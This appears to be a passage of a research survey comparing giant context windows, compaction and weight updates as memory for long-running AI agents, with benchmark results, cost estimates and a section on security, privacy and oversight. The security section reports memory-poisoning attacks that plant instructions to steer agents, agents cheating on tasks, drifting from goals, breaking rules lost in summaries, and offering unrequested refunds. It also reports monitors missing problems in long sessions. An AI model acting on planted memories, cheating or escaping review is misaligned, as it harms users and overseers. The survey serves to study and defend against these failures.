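If the model solves the second task but only two of the four after it, the reward for the second task is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. Leaving a faulty program behind therefore lowers the model's reward slightly.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained four versions on the same 9,600 smartphone tasks and tested them on SWE-Bench Pro. None of the training tasks involved software engineering.

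| Training | Fresh start | Running session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks, empty window | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, empty window | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Practice with a long history explains nearly all of the improvement. Adding the sequence of six tasks mainly reduced the agent's output, by 21% to 41% across the three tests. The extra reward for later tasks may have raised the score, which was 39.1 without it, but the difference is within the margin of error.

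The model had little left to learn from single tasks, and its average reward on them rose only 3% during training, from 0.537 to 0.555. When the same tasks followed a long history, the reward started at 0.232 and rose 91%. After training, the agent spent 2.7 turns per problem on tests in ongoing sessions, up from 1.1. Its score from a fresh start barely changed, so it had mostly learned to handle its own history.

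Even so, the trained model did six points better without the history. The researchers trained with windows of 128,000 tokens, and it is not yet known whether the same method would remove the losses at a million.

### The number of steps and the length of the text

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that long text isn't the main cause of failure. Mittal gave nine models artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as keeping track of several account balances through a series of operations. If each step succeeds with probability r and all H steps must be right, the whole task succeeds with probability

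$$P = r^H$$

If every step must be right for a task to succeed, the agent's chance of success is its success rate per step multiplied by itself once for each step, so an agent that gets 95% of steps right completes 44% of 16-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 100-step tasks. In most of Mittal's comparisons this formula fitted better than the alternatives, although the error rate also rose as a task went on.

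Mittal presented the same operations in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the text's length. The table shows how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell each time the number of steps doubled.

| Presentation | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, with the full history | 36% |
| One step at a time, with a shortened history | 50% |
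| All steps in one message | 33% |

Shortening the history made scores decline faster. The harness gave the model the current state and some recent messages, so a model that had recorded a wrong balance had little information to correct it with. Putting all the steps in one message lowered scores overall, but they declined at about the same rate.

This is reasonable evidence that a shortened history hurts when every step depends on the exact result of the one before. It is weak evidence about giant windows, because 32 short instructions take up a tiny part of even a small one. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old. On the only task that required using a tool, none of them succeeded more than a third of the time at 16 steps. By contrast, in tests by Froger and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved half of the SWE-Bench Pro problems, taking an average of 58 turns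 on each problem it attempted.

### Agents that choose when to summarize

Most harnesses compact an agent's history when it reaches a fixed length, even if the agent is in the middle of an argument. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, summarizing at fixed intervals turned 1,486 wrong answers right and 1,009 right answers wrong. Their alternative prompts the model at regular intervals to decide whether to summarize, using a short set of criteria. The model should summarize when it has settled part of the problem, and wait if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation.

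On three web-search benchmarks, the small open model GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6% with its full history and 41.5% when it summarized the history each time it reached a fixed length. When the model could choose when to summarize, it scored 41.0%. When it was also given criteria for choosing, it scored 46.4%, at about half the cost of keeping the full history. Two larger open models also gained about ten points over their full-history scores. The models could evidently write useful summaries but needed help deciding when to write them.

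In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 30 billion weights to choose when to summarize its history. While the model worked on practice tasks, a stronger model checked when it summarized, what it wrote and what it did next, and replaced any bad decision before it took effect. The researchers then trained the model on further tasks with reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model solved 30.4% of tasks with its full history and 28.8% when the harness forced a summary at 16,000 tokens. The trained model solved 39.6%, although the full history would have fitted in its 256,000-token window.

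Some of that gain must come from extra practice at programming. Supervised training on the corrected examples raised the score only to 32.2%, and reinforcement learning supplied the rest. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to summarize, it did worse, especially on a small budget, so the summaries also contributed.

Other training methods have brought smaller gains. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains an agent to do its task and write its summaries together, but the length of the context still determines when it summarizes. The method scored 32.7% in the same comparison. *SuffiCE* (2026) says that methods of this kind are immature and generalize poorly.

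### Why the findings seem to conflict

On some benchmarks, compaction makes almost no difference. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long jobs such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they summarized their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the 160,000-token limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more.

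VG and PS (2026) report in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* that a model with 27 billion weights and a 49,000-token window solved 53% of long programming sessions with compaction and 41% without. Their company, Bud Ecosystem, makes the software they tested.

| Study | Work | Effect of shortening the history |
|---|---|---|
| Froger and colleagues | Up to 40 separate problems in one session | 4 to 9 points better than a nearly full history |
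| Mittal | Up to 32 steps that depend on each other | Success falls faster |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | One hard search question | About 10 points better, if well timed |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoCompact | One software bug | 1.6 points worse when forced, 9.2 better after training |
| Salle and colleagues | One long job with progress saved in files | None for two models, up to about 20 points worse for a third |
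| VG and PS | One bug in a small window | 12 points better on long sessions |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much later work depends on earlier text. When an agent finishes a problem and moves on to an unrelated one, most of its history is a distraction. An agent tracking account balances needs its history, because losing one digit makes every later balance wrong. Long programming jobs fall in between. The goal stays fixed and the results are in files, so the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out.

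In the tests by VG and PS, compaction helped by leaving the model more room to reason, which a larger window would also do. Of 200 sessions without compaction, 102 ended because the model used up the rest of its window while reasoning, and only two ended because the conversation had become too long. Compaction stopped helping when sessions had a 45-minute limit, since writing a summary typically took more than two and a half minutes.

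Models also differ in how well they write summaries and recover from them. When the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

An agent can score well on a benchmark even when its summaries leave out instructions. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped, on average, about one of three rules against cheating, and nearly two were missing by the tenth. In the 44 real programming sessions they also examined, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone.

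Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a searchable file and told the agent where it was. No model did better with the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. Their tasks may have needed little from the old history, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit when the answer exists only there.

A full history can also be poorly organized. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of one coding model's file reads were of files it had already read. Each read added another copy to the history, and the older copies were often out of date. Showing the model only the current version of each file cut its input by 9% to 50% and left its success rate about the same. The million-token sessions might have gone better without the extra copies.

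### Whether experience makes an agent better at its job

Fixing 40 separate bugs is a weak test of learning, because an agent with no memory of the earlier fixes can do each one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of problems that share something the agent can discover only by working on them. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

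They measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that experience brings:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score from a fresh start}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score from a fresh start}}$$

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it has earned 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The highest gain across the six fields tested was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the window. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead.

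Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history beats systems designed for memory, but the differences are small. Claude Code, a harness that compacts automatically, gained 23.9% with the same model. With GPT-5.4, a system that extracts and retrieves memories gained 20.2%, and the full history gained 20.1%. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

The gains were also very uneven. Agents improved quickly at forecasting sales, the closest of these tasks to running a business, and at mapping which radio channels were in use. In poker, epidemiology and programming, they learned almost nothing from one problem to the next. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback.

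*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 sequences of five work assignments, written by more than 50 professionals in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. An agent must pass each assignment to get the next, and later ones build on what it learned earlier. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences. Giving agents feedback and a second try after a failure raised the typical pass rate by 5.3 points. But that gain combines the effects of the feedback and the extra attempt, so it doesn't show how much the earlier assignments helped.

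*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks test only whether an agent can recall its past. The two described here do measure performance on later tasks, but their sequences are short. Asawa and colleagues used tens of problems at a time and did not test models that update their weights.

### Six months of work, done four ways

A direct test would run the same model through the same six months of work several times, changing only which parts of its history it keeps. The payments company could serve as the setting, with a simulation supplying the 1,000 code changes and the reviewers' comments.

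| Version | What carries over to the next task |
|---|---|
| Fresh start | Only the current code |
| Full history | The whole record, in the window |
| Searchable files | A summary in a 100,000-token window, with the whole record in files |
| Updated weights | Changes made to the weights each night from the day's record |

A third of the tasks could be ordinary ones that a fresh agent can solve. Another third should depend on information from months earlier that was worded differently from the task. In the rest, an old lesson should have become wrong, for example because the bank now revises its rates at noon. Researchers would grade the results with hidden tests and calculate each version's monthly gain over the fresh start. They would need at least ten runs of each version, since one early mistake can affect everything that follows.

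Each version should also get the same amount of training in its own setup beforehand. Muse Glimmer's results show that without practice on long histories, the comparison would mostly measure which setup the model already knew.

No commercial model has a context window large enough to hold this agent's 270 million tokens of text, but a smaller trial is possible now. In the longest sessions that Froger and colleagues ran, 40 problems took up about 900,000 tokens. At that rate, SubQ Savant's window of four million tokens would hold nearly 180 problems.

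In the full experiment, the history would average 135 million tokens over the six months. At Savant's price for cached text, that is $1.35 a call, or about $208 for a change that takes 154 calls. With searchable files, rereading the agent's window would cost about 15 cents per change, plus the cost of searches. If a successful change is worth $1,000 to the company, the full history would have to raise the success rate by about 21 percentage points over searchable files to cover its extra cost, or by about two points if cached text were a tenth of the price.

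## Security, privacy and supervision of agents with very long memories

When an agent starts every task with an empty window, a mistake or a malicious document usually harms only that task. If the agent carries months of history, the same text stays in its memory and can affect every later decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the payments agent reads 100 outside documents a day and that one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. The agent then has a 1% chance of reading one on any given day and about a 71% chance over 125 working days. Giant windows, outside files and changed weights differ mainly in how easily someone can later find and remove the harmful text.

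### Planted and mistaken memories

Memory poisoning attacks put false text into an agent's stored memory to change its later behavior. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 such cases. Without defenses, the models did what the attacker wanted in 62.6% of cases on average. GPT-5 was the most accurate model with clean memories but also the most often misled, at 66.9%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

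Memories that kept whole passages were more vulnerable than memories that split the text into separate facts. A giant context window is closest to the memories that kept whole passages, since it keeps every document word for word, but Gao and colleagues did not test one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded under two of the defenses they tried.

| Defense | Record harmful on its face | Harmful only together with other records | Harmful only in a particular later situation |
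|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several defenses combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checking records before storing them works well against obvious attacks but less well when the harm appears only later. The combined defenses reduced accuracy with clean memories only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. But a plain giant context window has no storage step at which to run such a check.

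In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents containing planted memories. GPT-5.5 stored false user preferences in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the planted memory was meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. In a later conversation on a related subject, the system nearly always retrieved the planted memory, which then changed the agents' actions in 60% to 89% of cases.

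On unrelated tasks, the system retrieved planted memories only 13% to 18% of the time when those memories were meant to change the agent's actions. When it retrieved one, the memory affected the agent's actions in 6% to 17% of cases. A giant context window would hold the planted text during every task, so the agent would lose the protection of a retrieval step that usually leaves it out.

The best set of protective instructions cut storage of planted memories to 6.2% or less in every model. But when the researchers adapted the attack to this defense, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose to 64.6%. High success rates in this field should also be treated with some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known 2025 attack, with reported success above 95% at planting memories and mostly above 70% at changing behavior, was tested largely in idealized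 settings. However, in manual tests on real products by Pulipaka and colleagues, the planting step succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude.

Weights that change during use are vulnerable too. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, ran 100 hostile conversations with each of four small models that updated a set of add-on weights after each message. The updates raised the rate at which the models fulfilled harmful final requests by an average of 13 percentage points, and from 15% to 31% for Llama 3.1 8B. A filter on incoming messages flagged every hostile conversation before the final request, but a detector designed to catch unsafe weight updates missed every successful attack on the one model used to test it. The add-on weights lasted only until the end of the conversation, but a persistent agent would keep them.

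An agent's own experience can also make its behavior worse without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent write strategy notes from its own work over three rounds. With the notes in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Models trained on data they had generated themselves also became less safe. In another test, a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds that nobody had asked for.

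Even accurate memories can mislead an agent when they are irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored remarks about a user's personality, such as being careful with money, and gave eight models tasks where those remarks didn't apply. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored remarks were neutral. Such a memory can look useful until someone checks the result, as with the saved program that stopped at 130 contacts.

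Repair is easiest when memory consists of separate records. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records and repeated the task, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. Repairing a giant window or changed weights would require the slower methods described in earlier sections.

### Keeping to instructions over long runs

An agent may also drift from its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with one goal, such as reducing emissions, while messages pushed them towards another, such as profit. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

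The newer models did worse when they took over a history in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A company will probably replace its agent's model from time to time. The new model would then read months of work by a weaker one and might copy its habits, whether that work is stored in a giant context window or in files.

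As conversations get longer, agents seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a debugging task with formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, yet it always included a required incident number. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have thought the agent was following its rules. One model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules, so the problem isn't universal. The conversations reached only about 35,000 tokens, and agents may stop following rules about formatting sooner than rules about money.

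Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real work sessions in *ContextEcho*, mostly in programming, one of which ran to 9,643 agent steps. They stopped the sessions at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In 17 of 23 models, the answers moved away from the usual cautious assistant's tone by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often present at the first measurement. Compaction did not reliably reset it, but one short reminder restored the tone in nearly all the models they tried it on. These results are evidence about tone more than obedience. The histories placed before the questions were only about 30,000 characters long, so the results provide little evidence about very large windows.

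Refusals are also inconsistent in long contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that with up to 200,000 tokens of added text, some models refused harmful requests more often and others less often.

Compaction creates a different problem because summaries can leave rules out. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and then asked them to break those rules. No model broke a rule when it had the full history, but the violation rate after compaction was 30%. The rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary omitted it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result, with no violations when the summary kept the limits and a rate of 87% when it omitted them.

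This supports keeping the full record, but the advantage may not last at greater lengths. In one of Chen's tests, the uncompressed history was only 5,900 tokens long, and Gamage found compliance with rules declining in histories several times that size. Both found that repeating the rules restored compliance. Chen's version took about 47 tokens, few enough for any harness to add to every call, whatever the size of the window.

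Salle and colleagues found misconduct that lost rules don't explain. When agents cheated on programming tasks, they started before the first compaction, while the rules against cheating were still in the window. The number of rules lost also varied by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5.

### Deleting what an agent knows about someone

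Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some circumstances have their personal data erased "without undue delay". If a customer of the payments company makes such a request, the work involved depends on the design:

| Design | Where the data may be | What deletion takes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The original entry, and any notes, summaries, indexes and backups made from it | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it |
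| Giant window | The log, and the keys and values of all later tokens | Deleting it from the log, then rebuilding the cache from that point |
| Changed weights | Spread through the weights, and in the log if the company keeps one | Retraining from an earlier copy without the data, or trying to remove its effects |

Files are the simplest case because a program can find and delete an entry without touching the model. The difficult part, according to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), is what the system inferred from the entry. If a note draws on f messages and people ask to delete a share p of all messages, the chance that the note can stay is about

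$$(1-p)^f$$

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time and a summary based on 300 messages only 5% of the time. The operator should therefore have the agent write many small notes, each from a few messages. *Forget the Lineage* also describes encrypting memories and destroying the key, which makes them unreadable even in backups.

Current products don't reliably delete what they remember. *ForgetMeNot* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested this by giving invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then deleting them. All five still revealed some of the details. The memory that users could inspect also showed about 20% less than the agents had stored. The companies don't publish how their products' memory works, so the audit couldn't determine where the remaining copies were.

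With a giant window, the company would have to rebuild the cache, because hiding the passage from attention leaves later keys and values that the model computed partly from it. At Savant's price for new input, rereading the payments agent's 270 million tokens would cost at most $27, so the company could afford to collect the day's requests and rebuild the cache once a night. But at Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million tokens, each rebuild would cost up to $540.

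Memories are hardest to erase when they are stored by changing a model's weights. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the right to erasure can apply to personal data inside a model, and that methods for making models forget are not ready for use. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator says that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

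The nightly copies of the weights suggested earlier would help, but if the customer's data arrived on day 40 of 125, the agent would have to repeat 86 days of training. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that the result of such training depends on the order of its stages, so the operator would need a full training history, which most systems don't keep.

### What reviewers can read

The payments agent produces about 2 million tokens of commands, results and reasoning a day. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read one day's output and about 25 years of full-time work to read a billion tokens. Supervisors therefore have to rely on searches, summaries or other models. A model could read the day's log for about 20 cents at Savant's prices, so the main question is whether it would notice a problem.

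*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven model reviewers on records of agent sessions 2 to 64 turns long. Two of them were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this drop. A company would have to test its reviewer on sessions as long as those it will review, with known problems planted in the records.

Reviewers do much better with text than with a model's internal activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reviewers had to distinguish a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two false claims. A model reading the transcript closed more than 90% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score. Several methods using a model's internal activations closed about 18% for one model and at most 7% once the accounts were reworded.

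A reviewer would probably learn little from reading a KV cache directly, because it consists of the model's internal numbers. If the operator keeps the text from which the model computed the cache, the reviewer can read that instead. The learned caches that Epoch AI suggested for storing know-how would be harder to review, since they have no source text.

When an agent's memories are stored in its weights, reviewers can only question the model and test its behavior. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) asks, "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a model's outward behavior can't guarantee that it will stay safe after its next update. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine rules that rely on assessing a model, and suggests monitoring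 after release. *Learning to Remember* (2026) recommends recording every change to the weights and its source.

A good argument for giant windows is that a complete, unedited record is easier to audit than a chain of summaries, where details omitted from one summary may be missing from the next. The agent itself usually writes those summaries, and an agent that has broken a rule may have little reason to mention it. With a giant window, the auditor can also be sure that the agent had the whole record available when it made a decision.

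But a company can keep a complete log whatever the size of the window. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends logs that nobody can alter and a record of which passages the system retrieved and what each summary was based on. With a short window, such a log could be more informative than a giant window. If the agent decided on a refund with 16,000 tokens in its window, an auditor could read all of them in about 50 minutes. With 270 million tokens, the cause could be anywhere in the window, and removing a suspect passage to see whether the decision changes could require the model to reread most of the record.

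Keeping complete logs for auditors also conflicts with customers' right to have their data erased. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* proposes that the system keep proof of a deletion without keeping the deleted content. An auditor would then know that something was deleted on a certain date, but not whether it had influenced the agent's decisions.
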